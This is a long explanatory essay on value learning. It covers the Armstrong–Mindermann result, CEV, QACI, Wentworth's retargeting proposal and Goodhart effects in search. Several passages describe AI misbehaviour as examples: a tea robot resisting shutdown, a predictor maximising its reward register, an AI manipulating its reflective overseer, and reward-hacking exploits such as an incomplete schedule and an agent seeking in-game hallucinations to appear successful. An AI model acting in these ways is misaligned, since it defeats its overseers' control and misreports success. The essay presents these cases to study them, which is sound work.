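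Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy an AI follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. If the smoker could lose 100 points under the worst policy, an AI that knew nothing about her planner could not guarantee that she would lose fewer than 50.

They compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies the same objection to inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games. It also argues that if some values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, people have no true utility function to find. An agent like Dewey's can be unsure which utility function is right, but it assumes that one of them is.

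### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this rule would help here, measuring an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the smoker's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a plain description of what she does. The indifferent explanation is barely longer, since it adds only a statement that she values nothing. The perfectly rational explanation instead adds a point of reward for doing whatever the description specifies, and reversing the signs takes only a few more symbols. In a talk about the paper, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational".

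The sensible explanation probably has to be longer than the one in which people are perfectly rational, because it must also specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include such differences.

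This last step is a conjecture, unlike the mathematics before it, and critics have focused on it. One argues that if people's brains really contain something like goals and a flawed planner, the shortest description of their behaviour might mention both, so the sensible explanation might be the simplest even though it is complicated. Armstrong replied that it would be the simplest only if there were some simple way to calculate people's biases from their behaviour, and nobody has found one.

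The same critic objected that the argument would also discredit physics. A theory of the universe combines laws with starting conditions, and it also has silly versions, such as an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that ever happens. These don't mislead physicists. Armstrong answered that physicists are trying to predict events, and simplicity works well for that. An observer who could predict a person perfectly would still need a further step to separate her goals from her mistakes.

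The critic seems right that being "almost as simple" doesn't make the silly explanations almost as likely. In the standard formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so one that is ten bits longer is 1,024 times less likely. This would strongly favour the sensible explanation if it were the shortest, but nobody has shown that it is, and its mirror image might be just as short in another programming language. The critic also suspects that simplicity isn't enough, because people would still have to debate which parts of the mind an AI should serve and which it should correct.

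### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that value learning needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as a mistake. One such assumption might be that what the smoker says when she isn't craving a cigarette should be given more weight than what she does when she is. Under that assumption, the evidence favours helping her quit. Someone who gave more weight to her actions would reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

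Her friends would mostly agree that she wants to quit, so people must share many assumptions of this kind, but they don't share all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour differently, and research showing that the order of survey questions affects what people say about their own values. A few assumptions may not be enough either. Armstrong has said that two bits of information would rule out the silliest explanations, but others nearly as silly would replace them.

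Some researchers assume that people make particular mistakes, such as overvaluing immediate rewards. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work of this kind assumes a person's policy stays fixed. That assumption is a poor fit for people who are still learning, such as a smoker trying one way of quitting after another.

One commenter suggested using more of what people say, since remarks such as "if I were more rational, I'd be exercising" are evidence about the planner as well as the policy. Armstrong replied that an AI needs an assumption about when to believe such remarks. Better data on the brain might not remove the need for assumptions either. In a discussion under one of Armstrong's posts, Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, guessed that even a perfect brain model would help only if combined with a rule for reading beliefs, preferences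 and biases from it.

Language models make this problem less severe in practice. They would probably interpret the smoker's behaviour much as her friends do, because their training text contains people's judgements about what counts as a mistake. This is consistent with the theorem, because developers who rely on those judgements are also making a normative assumption, even if they don't have to write it out.

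### Practising on simulated people

An AI might also learn how people make mistakes by practising on agents whose goals are known. One proposal draws inspiration from the game of Go. Nobody could write down exactly what makes a good move, but DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to predict expert moves, improved by playing against itself, and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

The proposal is to train a neural network, the predictor, in virtual worlds with many simulated users. The predictor doesn't see a user's goal, but it scores well if it works out the goal and helps to fulfil it. After practising with enough kinds of user, it would be ready to learn the values of real people.

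Morality is harder to score than a game of Go, as the proposal's author concedes. But in a simulation the designers write each user's goal, so they can calculate the score exactly. They score against the goal the user had at the start, so the predictor gains nothing by changing what the user wants. The author also hopes that the predictor would learn to accept being switched off. A robot that values only making tea has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and one that values being switched off more than making tea has a reason to switch itself off. A predictor serving the user would do neither, because the user wants a cup of tea and doesn't want to fight the robot.

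A commenter raised the case of a smoker who complains about smoking. If the simulated users always do what they want, the predictor will learn that she wants to smoke while complaining about it. Designers could include users with unwanted addictions, but they would have to decide what makes an addiction unwanted, which builds a normative assumption into the simulation. One reply suggested that a powerful AI could avoid the choice by suppressing withdrawal symptoms and curing lung cancer, although a weaker one might keep her smoking.

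Byrnes also worried that simulated users would teach the predictor odd lessons that don't apply to people. The author hoped to prevent this by simulating a wide variety of users and searching for ones that the predictor misunderstands. OpenAI had similarly trained a robot-hand controller in simulations with varied physics, and the skill carried over to a real hand.

His other objection was that two different goals can produce identical behaviour throughout training. Suppose the computer stores each user's final satisfaction score in a particular memory location, register 7. One predictor might learn to satisfy the user, and another to make the number in register 7 as large as possible. In a secure simulation, both would help the user perfectly. If the second later became able to tamper with the computer, it would no longer need to satisfy the user. The author had argued that the predictor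 wouldn't pursue anything training didn't reward, just as AlphaGo doesn't draw smiley faces on the board. But training rewards both of these goals equally, so the argument gives no reason to expect the predictor to learn the right one.

Another commenter asked what would train the predictor once it left the simulation, since the real world has no score. The author suggested that the predictor's learned model of human values could provide one. The commenter thought this was a terrible idea, because a powerful AI would then be improving itself according to a model that might be wrong and might never change.

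### How well simulated practice carries over

Developers already train assistants on simulated users, so researchers can measure part of this dispute. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small language model as assistants, using different simulators. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another was a language model further trained on real users' messages to chatbots. During training, AI judges scored each conversation. The judges were given what the simulated user wanted, but the assistant had to work it out.

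In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained against the role-playing model won 51% of comparisons with the original assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained against the simulator based on real messages won 58%. Role-playing models tend to be predictable and cooperative, while people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated.

Making the role-playing models larger didn't help on a benchmark drawn from real conversations, but making the other simulator larger did. The choice of simulator made no significant difference on mathematics and coding tasks. In creative writing, where success depends more on what the user wants, the better simulator led the assistant to meet 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements.

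These results suggest that practice with simulated users can carry over to real people, but that variety among the simulated users may not be enough. Assistants trained with role-playing models did better on the benchmark when those models were given different personalities, but they still did worse than the assistant trained on realistic users. The skill Suh and colleagues tested was also much easier than learning someone's values, because a user's goal in their study was something like getting a text rewritten concisely.

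Other recent work also hides information from an assistant that its designers have. In *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), one assistant knows a simulated user's beliefs and goals and writes example replies. A second assistant learns from the replies without seeing those beliefs and goals. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) removes parts of a complete request so that an assistant learns to ask about them, then tests the assistant with real users.

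### Looking for the person inside the AI's model of the world

An AI that predicts the world well will need a model of the people in it. Soares suggested in 2015 that designers might mark part of an AI's world model as "the operator" and write rules for extracting that person's preferences. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a proposal from August 2022, develops a similar idea in four steps:

1. The AI learns a world model, which training judges only on how well it predicts observations.
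2. An "Agentometer" and a recognition program find the operator in the model and estimate the operator's policy.
3. A "Utiliscope" converts that estimate into probabilities for different utility functions.
4. When the result is good enough, designers attach a search for actions that score highly on those utility functions.

The Utiliscope favours utility functions that are simple and that the operator is good at satisfying. In its most basic form, the weight it gives a utility function $U$ is

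$$w(U) = \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{q(U)}$$

$K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $U$, and $q(U)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen policy would score higher on $U$ than the operator does.

This criterion makes the normative assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want. This counts against the anti-rational explanation of the smoker, because nearly any random policy would serve her supposed values better than her own does. The perfectly rational explanation also does badly, because a utility function that rewards exactly what she does is as long as a description of her whole life. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument doesn't apply directly here, since the Utiliscope penalizes only the complexity of the utility function, not that of the whole explanation.

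It could still infer the wrong goal for the smoker. Suppose the model covered only her smoking, and "smoke at every craving" and "stay healthy" were equally simple goals. If one random policy in 1,024 beat her at smoking and one in four beat her at staying healthy, smoking would get 256 times as much weight as staying healthy. According to the proposal, a complicated list of exceptions should usually be a worse explanation of irrational behaviour than a lack of skill. That seems reasonable for occasional lapses, but less so for an addict, who pursues her next cigarette skilfully.

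The Agentometer might also pick out the wrong agent, because chess programs, thermometers and even evolution could look more intelligent than a person and have simpler goals. An earlier proposal narrows the search to agents that caused the AI to exist, but the recognition program would still have to be very reliable.

The method also needs the world model to describe people in usable terms. John Wentworth argues in *Alignment By Default* that a powerful system trained only to predict might well learn human values. He put the chance that AI would turn out aligned without special effort at about 10%. Even if the model contains the right concepts, they may change as the AI learns. Soares gives the example of an AI meant to make diamonds, which its programmers define by how carbon atoms bond. If the AI later adopts a theory of physics based on protons, neutrons and electrons, it may no longer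 find any "carbon atoms" in its model, so its goal would refer to nothing.

The researchers behind the proposal built a toy version with a handful of possible policies and utility functions, but they didn't know how to identify the separate programs running inside a neural network. They became more doubtful about the plan after writing the proposal. One came to see hidden goals in the AI's own learned parts as the main problem, and another stopped expecting advanced AI to have the separate components that the plan requires. They also acknowledge that people may not resemble utility maximizers closely enough for the method to work. In that case, the Utiliscope would return a simple utility function whose best outcomes the operator wouldn't endorse. Some other proposals try to avoid this risk by referring to what people would want after further reflection.

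## Goals that refer to human values without describing them

Indirect normativity is the attempt to give an AI its values by referring to them without describing them, so that the AI has to work out what they are. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of referring to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Such an instruction can be complete even when the people giving it can't say what it requires, just as someone can tell a waiter "the same as my sister, please" without knowing what she ordered.

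Such a goal can be exact even if nobody can compute it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, an essay on Bostrom's book, compares it to the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$. No computer could count them, but a standard theorem gives a very good estimate, about one in every $8.8 \times 10^{29}$ numbers up to that limit. The hope is that an AI could similarly estimate what people value by reasoning about a definition it could never fully compute.

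Some proposals define the goal as the result of a procedure, usually a long period of reflection. Others refer to a concept that an AI has already learned.

### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

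In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. An AI that could read Fred's mind might find that he simply hates Steve, that he made up the reason afterwards, and that he sincerely believes hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the murder out of Fred's volition.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this to everyone alive. The AI works out what people would want if they had more knowledge, could think faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had matured together for longer. It then acts only where people would want the same thing. In the example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want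 not to be, but it shouldn't choose pizza toppings, because people might never agree on the best ones.

Yudkowsky names three things that make an extrapolation less trustworthy. Spread means the AI can't predict what someone would want. Muddle means the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. If the spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

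Yudkowsky also thought that distant extrapolations should carry more weight as warnings than as instructions. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's far-future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a fair reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Later in the essay, he became less sure about building such rules in from the start, because requiring broad agreement might make the programmers' first attempt too hard to correct. He intended CEV only as a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace with a different procedure or with no AI at all.

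To formalize CEV, designers would need a rule for computing a person's volition from their brain state and the AI's knowledge, and another for combining billions of volitions. The AI would have to predict how all those minds would develop and influence one another, and recognize where its predictions became unreliable.

Nearly every phrase in the definition of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) depends on human judgement. Arbital concedes that even "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem complicated and value-laden, and suggests that designers might first have to build an AI that has learned to do what people mean, then tell it to carry out CEV. It advises against CEV as the goal of a first powerful AI. On this account, people could use CEV only after solving much of the alignment problem another way.

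Somebody also has to decide whether to look at the result before the AI acts on it. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a CEV procedure, preview the future it would bring, and are horrified that it contains no glorious deaths in battle. They lose the benefit of the procedure if they override the result, but if they refuse to look, an unnoticed error might lead the AI to turn their world into paperclips. As one compromise, Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who sees the outcome and answers only yes or no.

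### One person with centuries to think

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, replaced humanity with a single imagined thinker. According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, designers would make a mathematical model of one human brain and specify an environment in which it could spend centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's goal would be whatever utility function the thinker arrived at:

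$$U = \text{Reflect}(B, E, T)$$

Here $B$ is the model of the brain, $E$ is the environment, and $T$ is the time allowed.

Christiano thought this was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. It would also let people facing a catastrophe concentrate on surviving it and leave the philosophy to someone with more time.

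Instead of simulating the centuries of thought, the AI could use reasoning to estimate how they would probably end, and it could learn a lot by watching living people or asking them questions. But it might take over a great deal of computing power to improve its estimate.

The AI might also be able to influence the answer. If the imagined thinker tries to predict what the AI will do and takes that into account when choosing $U$, the AI has a reason to behave in whatever way would lead the thinker to choose a goal that is easy to satisfy. A sensible precaution is for the thinker not to model the AI, at least until the thinker knows how to do so safely.

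*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that some of the formula's seemingly technical choices are ethical ones. For example, hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, which is a reason to leave it out of the model. But people who had never been hungry might have less sympathy for those who are. Designers would also have to choose whom to simulate, from what age, in what surroundings and for how many years. Nobody has useful intuitions about how long to run a simulation, even though people have thought about right and wrong for thousands of years.

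The essay acknowledges that these choices might not matter, because nearly every thinker might eventually reach the same conclusion, but it considers this too uncertain to risk the future on. The objection about time seems the easiest to answer, since the thinker could decide when to stop, but the choice of person is much harder to avoid.

### Asking what someone would have answered

Tamsin Leake's version, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), starts from one real day in a person's life. The AI's program first creates a large file of random data, called the question, and sends it to the person's computer. The person thinks for a day and sends back another file, called the answer. The AI does nothing else until the answer arrives. Its goal depends on what the person would have answered if the question had been different.

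The first imagined question might ask for a utility function that represents human values. The next question would include the person's answer and ask for a better one. The chain would end when an answer began with an agreed phrase meaning that the work was finished, followed by a formula for the AI to maximize. A chain of 36,500 questions would contain a century of work, although nobody in it would experience more than a day. Each imagined version of the person would know only what the previous one had written down, so any insight that the person couldn't put into a file would be lost.

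The real day is over before the AI begins to act, so the AI can't manipulate the person into giving a more convenient answer.

The hard part is formalizing how to swap one question for another. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* uses a function that finds the question file in a mathematical description of the world, separates it from everything else, and replaces it with another file. A second function has to find the corresponding answer. Such a function would nearly always return garbage when applied to an arbitrary world, and the hope is that the correct cases would outweigh the noise. Leake and Persson later published a mathematical version, *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, which they believed filled in most of the critical details. The AI would still have to work out which world it was in and predict a person's thoughts over a very long chain.

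*Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change*, from Leake's research organization, argues that a file with a causal link to a person is an easier target than diamonds. A goal about diamonds can stop referring to anything when the AI changes its theory of physics, as in Soares's example. The drawback is that the person in the interval gets a great deal of power. If that person cared only about diamonds, the AI would fill the world with diamonds. Choosing the person is therefore the main value judgement in QACI, and the mathematics doesn't help with that choice.

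### Pointing to what the AI already knows

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who thought AI researchers could teach machines ordinary ethics fairly easily, suggested a much simpler way to refer to human values. In a review that *Superintelligence 20* quotes, he proposes choosing a group of admirable people who are now dead, having the AI read their biographies, and instructing it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of."

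The people have to be dead so that the AI can't manipulate their preferences. Davis thought the rule was easy to explain and resembled one way people acquire a moral sense. He intended it as a minimum standard that would stop an AI from exterminating or enslaving humanity, and he didn't propose it for everyday decisions. He acknowledged that the rule would be useless until an AI understood people very well. That was a serious limitation when he wrote, but it is much less serious now.

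One participant in the reading group worried that an AI might rewrite the books that identify the admired people. Another replied that designers should make the goal refer to the people themselves, not to any record of them, and saw no reason to think this impossible. The first participant also suspected that much of the difficulty lay in defining "disapprove". George Washington never formed a view on copying a human mind into a computer, so Davis's simple rule would need a small reflection procedure, in which the AI decides how much to explain to an imagined Washington before asking for his opinion.

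Another objection was that an advanced civilization would face many moral questions that nobody has considered yet. Davis thought it more dangerous to let an AI answer such questions for itself, and wrote that he would feel safer with an AI guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700. He has a point about the danger, but many respected people accepted slavery in 1700, so a group chosen by the standards of that time might not rule out one of the two disasters that his rule was meant to prevent.

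John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* looks for the reference inside the AI itself. It supposes that researchers have excellent interpretability tools, meaning methods for working out what a neural network represents and how it computes. They would then take three steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept for whatever they want it to aim at, such as the user's intention.
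2. Find the process by which the AI searches for plans.
3. Rewire that process so that it searches for plans that serve the concept.

The plan assumes that the AI divides up the world roughly as people do and has a general-purpose search process whose target researchers can change. If both assumptions hold, researchers can set the AI's goal directly, without relying on rewards to instil it.

A critic doubted the second assumption, because a system trained hard for one goal develops shortcuts suited to that goal. For example, if someone changed the chess program Stockfish's goal to having as many pawns as possible, its table of solved endgames would be useless. Another critic objected that the rules of thumb that guide a search are specific to its setting and goal. Wentworth replied that many of them depend on the environment but not on the goal. For instance, straight-line distance, ignoring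 the walls, helps in planning a route between any two points in a maze. He also cited a colleague who had taken on jobs as different as designing an office and getting books shipped abroad by Christmas. People clearly can switch goals, but the critic he was answering doubted that anyone could easily fix a person's goal by editing their brain.

Wentworth says the plan doesn't settle which concept to choose. He guesses that an AI is more likely to have a usable concept of "user intention" than of "human values". He also guesses that people would often have to compose the target from the AI's concepts instead of finding it ready-made. He wouldn't want to try the plan on a superintelligence, because a slight error in the target could be fatal.

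Seth Herd's *Goals selected from learned knowledge* (2024) presents the general version of the proposal. Developers usually try to produce good goals by rewarding behaviour that seems to reflect them, which is imprecise. Herd proposes letting a system learn all kinds of concepts by any method, then selecting its goals from among them. For an agent built around a language model, this might just mean writing the goal as a sentence. The agent would then pursue the goal according to its own understanding of the sentence, which could be wrong.

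All three proposals need less new mathematics than CEV or QACI does. People have to identify the concept, and in Wentworth's version they also have to find it inside a network. The AI then has to apply the concept to every plan it considers. The main human judgement is the choice of concept, although the AI's concepts also reflect the judgements of the people whose writing it learned from.

### Does it help that language models understand values?

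Soon after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that it should change people's minds about how hard alignment is. In his view, Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had expected that one very difficult part of alignment would be writing a function that judges outcomes about as accurately as ordinary people do. GPT-4 seemed to come close to that accuracy. If someone asked it whether to ruin a new suit to save a drowning child, it gave the answer most people would.

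Barnett distinguished between an AI that understands what people value and a function that returns judgements on request. An AI could understand human values and still lie about them or keep quiet. The function is more useful because people and other programs can use it. He didn't claim that AI systems would automatically care about what they understood.

One reply was that the researchers he criticized had always expected a superintelligence to know what people want, and that the difficulty was making it want the same things. Experience corrects false beliefs but not bad preferences. A robot that wrongly believes a door is open will learn that it is closed by walking into it, but a robot that wants to lock people out of their homes can keep doing so without encountering any evidence that it shouldn't.

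This is true, but it concerns the later problem of installing a goal, so it doesn't refute Barnett's narrower claim. That claim seems right about ordinary situations. The future function in the Outcome Pump example used only a photograph and a distance, whereas a designer today could ask a language model whether the user would be happy with the explosion. Models have also improved since Barnett made his argument. His point weakens premise 3 of the circularity argument, because a rough version of the missing specification now exists in a form a search could use.

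GPT-4's success with ordinary questions may not carry over to the outcomes a powerful AI could bring about. People trained GPT-4 partly by rating its answers, so it learned to predict what people say they approve of after brief thought, which usually resembles common sense. But if a much more capable system searches for the plan that such a predictor rates highest, it will consider plans unlike anything the raters saw, and it may find one that the predictor rates too highly.

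AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes the underlying problem as extending a concept sensibly to situations that differ from those in which an AI learned it. For example, an AI that recognizes hot dogs might have to decide whether a new combination of sausage and bread counts as one. Similarly, someone who learns about special relativity has to rethink the concept of mass. Physicists found two ways to extend it, one that depends on an object's speed and one that doesn't, and the observations behind the older concept couldn't have settled which to call "mass".

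Values have similar gaps. Everyone in the care home agrees that a visit from the woman's daughter is good, but they may disagree about whether a convincing simulation of the daughter would count as a visit. A model trained on their past judgements might answer confidently, even though those judgements didn't settle the question. Barnett's evidence shows that models have learned the concepts people have, but designers would need more than that to answer new questions of this kind.

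### When considered views don't converge

The woman in the care home who hides her pain is a good test case for these proposals. Suppose she and the nurse still disagree after learning every relevant fact and hearing every argument. The nurse thinks the robot should report serious pain, while the woman thinks her privacy matters more. Suppose, too, that the rest of humanity is just as divided after reflection.

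Under CEV, the robot would act on the wishes both sides share, such as not sedating the woman through her daughter's visit. On the disputed point, it should leave the options open. But it must either tell the nurse that afternoon or stay silent, and staying silent until humanity reaches agreement gives the woman what she wants.

CEV therefore needs a way to resolve disagreements as well as find agreement. Arbital discusses a smaller version of this problem, in which a helper brings one kind of juice to two people. If there is no juice that both would like, the helper should find one that the first person likes and the second doesn't mind, and might flip a coin to decide who comes first. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If a group's influence were its size multiplied by the strength of its preference,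 the smaller group would win when its members cared more than six times as much. That calculation needs a common scale for how much different people care, the same difficulty that arose with the sandwich drone's two utility functions.

People could instead let the extrapolated volitions bargain. Arbital had suggested a model by Bostrom in which the parties negotiate like members of a parliament. If negotiations fail, the model picks one party at random to decide everything. In 2023, Yudkowsky added a note agreeing with Thomas Cederborg that this would be disastrous. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If each of the others would create a heaven worth 1 to everybody, the random choice has an expected value for them of

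$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01.$$

An outcome worth nothing would be slightly better for them than taking that chance. The 1% could therefore demand nearly all the world's resources in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot this problem, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV. His admission is good evidence that a rule can look fair to careful people despite a terrible flaw.

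The choice of whom to include also affects the result. Arbital's account gives everyone alive an equal say, on the grounds that this is simple and hard to object to. A commenter disputes this and lists alternatives, such as weighting people by their present influence or including the dead, future generations or other creatures, but finds none of them obviously right. Arbital also considers what should happen if 90% of people would, even after reflection, approve of creating artificial people and hurting them. Its suggested remedy first gives the extrapolated volitions of the project's contributors a veto. If they use it, the AI extrapolates again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had the power. If they reject that result too, the AI shuts down. This might avert a catastrophe, but it gives the people who built the AI a larger say than everyone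 else.

If hardly any wishes turned out to cohere, Arbital says designers should suspect their definition of volition and try another. It warns against trying a dozen definitions, because the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

The other two procedures avoid the disagreement by consulting only one person. The robot will probably report the pain if designers model the nurse's brain or send the question file to her computer, but it will probably keep the woman's secret if they choose her instead. Even one person's reflections might end differently depending on what they read or thought about first, and the formula's answer wouldn't show that it was a close call. Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that an advanced AI shouldn't have a utility function at all, partly because utility functions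 are poorly suited to independent aims that can't be reduced to one another. Christiano's thinker and the person in QACI would both have to express their conclusions as a utility function.

The result of Davis's rule depends on how he fills in the details. If half of his admired people would seriously disapprove of reporting the pain and the other half would seriously disapprove of concealing it, neither action is "mostly" disapproved of, so the robot may do either. If most of them would seriously disapprove of both, it may do neither, which is impossible. The rule still forbids the worst outcomes in both cases, as Davis intended, but the robot needs some other way to choose what to do.

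A learned concept of human values has the same problem, though it is harder to see. The model learned from text by people on both sides, so its concept may reflect whichever view appears more often, or its answer may change with the wording of the question. Wentworth prefers to target the user's intention, which is more definite, but only once someone has decided whether the user is the nurse or the woman.

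More intelligence wouldn't solve this. Even if an AI could describe the disagreement perfectly and predict how each side would respond to every compromise, it would still need a rule for acting when people disagree. If it derived that rule from their reflections, they might disagree about the rule too.

### How much people still have to supply

Referring to human values can greatly shorten what people have to write, but it doesn't remove the circularity. As Yudkowsky puts it, "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." Before an AI can ask humanity for a better definition of volition, it needs a first definition that works well enough to answer extremely complex questions. He hoped that many acceptable starting points would lead to the same result, but accepted that they might lead to different results, each best by its own standard.

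People disagree about how much they can leave to the AI. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano leaves open the possibility that they could delegate even decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. But an AI given this task must choose what to read, what to compute and when to stop, so it needs a workable way of making decisions from the start.

A goal that refers to human values is still much shorter than a complete account of human morality. The person in the wheelchair doesn't have to list everything that matters about rescuing their mother if the goal can refer to their own judgement of the outcome. Information about what people value stays in their minds, or in a model that has learned from them, and the designers specify where to find it. This also leaves room for people to discover that their present views are wrong.

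A mistake in the address can do as much damage as a mistake in the values, and is probably harder to notice. A nurse reading a list of principles can see that it leaves out family visits, but hardly anyone could tell that a formula for replacing a file in a mathematical model of the world picks out the wrong file. People could test the formula on easy cases such as Fred's diamond, where nearly everyone agrees on what he would want. But on the questions where they most need the procedure, they can compare its answers only with their present judgement, and a surprising answer could mean either that the procedure has failed or that they have something to learn.

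## Why a strong search exploits errors in its test

Any test for candidate goals contains some errors. HumanoidBench's walking test, for instance, gave high scores to robots that flailed or hopped backwards. An error like this may do no harm when a search compares three candidates, but a search through millions is much more likely to include a candidate that benefits from it. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

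### The best of ten and the best of a thousand

In the simplest case, a candidate's score $S$ is its true value $V$ plus an independent error $Z$. Suppose $V$ and $Z$ both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The search has access only to $S$ and returns the candidate with the highest score.

Scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of ten candidates scores about 2.2. To find out what that candidate is worth, we can use an identity from Gao and colleagues. When both means are zero, it reduces to

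$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}\; s.$$

The two variances are equal here, so the winner is worth half its score:

| Candidates tried | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

More search still helps here. The best of 1,000 is worth about twice as much as the best of ten, although its score overstates its value by 2.3 points instead of 1.1. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this overestimate to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

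Some errors don't affect a search. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a test overrates every candidate by three points, their ranking stays the same.

The search in the table usually misses the best candidate, but missing it doesn't necessarily do harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) counts an agent's performance as detrimental only if things turn out worse than if nobody had deployed it, and even then the damage may be as small as a broken vase. Performance becomes catastrophic as its value approaches that of a course of events unrelated to what people want, in which they lose most of what they have built up.

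### A candidate that breaks the test

More search can stop helping if a few candidates can break the test. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits a bug to score 100 although it is worth 0, and the others are as before. A search through ten candidates has a 1% chance of including an exploit, and its winner is worth 1.1 on average. With 100 candidates, the average rises to 1.6. With 1,000, the chance of including an exploit is 63% and the average falls to 0.8. With 10,000, an exploit almost always wins and the average is close to 0.

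*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports a real bug of this kind, found while comparing methods that use a language model to improve programs over many rounds. One task was to schedule 100 transactions to finish as quickly as possible, but the test never checked that a schedule included all of them. In 2 of 40 independent runs, one method produced a program that scheduled only one transaction. It scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result. A single run would have had a 5% chance of finding the exploit, but choosing the highest-scoring program from all 40 runs would have selected it.

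Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general result about heavy-tailed errors. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. If errors have a much heavier tail than true values, a candidate with an enormous score probably has an enormous error, so the score says almost nothing about its value. As the score $t$ that a candidate must reach gets higher,

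$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid V + Z \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

The candidates that pass are then no better, on average, than a random one. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, meaning that the search has achieved nothing, not that it has caused a disaster. If the errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently light tails, and true value has no upper bound, the average true value of the candidates that pass grows without limit as the search gets stronger.

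Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. This is only mildly reassuring, because light-tailed scores are evidence of light-tailed errors but not proof. They also doubt that real errors are independent of true value. The errors clearly weren't independent in the scheduling example, since the program got its high score by leaving the work undone.

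*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems finding solutions that surprised their developers. In one, an agent playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations within the game that made it appear to have succeeded. The researchers chose these cases because they were surprising, so they can't show how common such exploits are, but they come from many areas of machine learning.

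### A searched reward and a reset button

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested whether a search for reward functions would find one that was useful on a new task and resistant to a new exploit. The rewards worked like simple drives. An agent had four needs, which it could relieve by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, or operating a door or box. Each need had a weight, an amount of relief per event and a refill rate, making twelve numbers in all. If $h_k$ is the level of need $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight, the reward at each step is the fall in the total drive $D$:

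$$r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1}), \qquad D(h) = \sum_k w_k h_k^2$$

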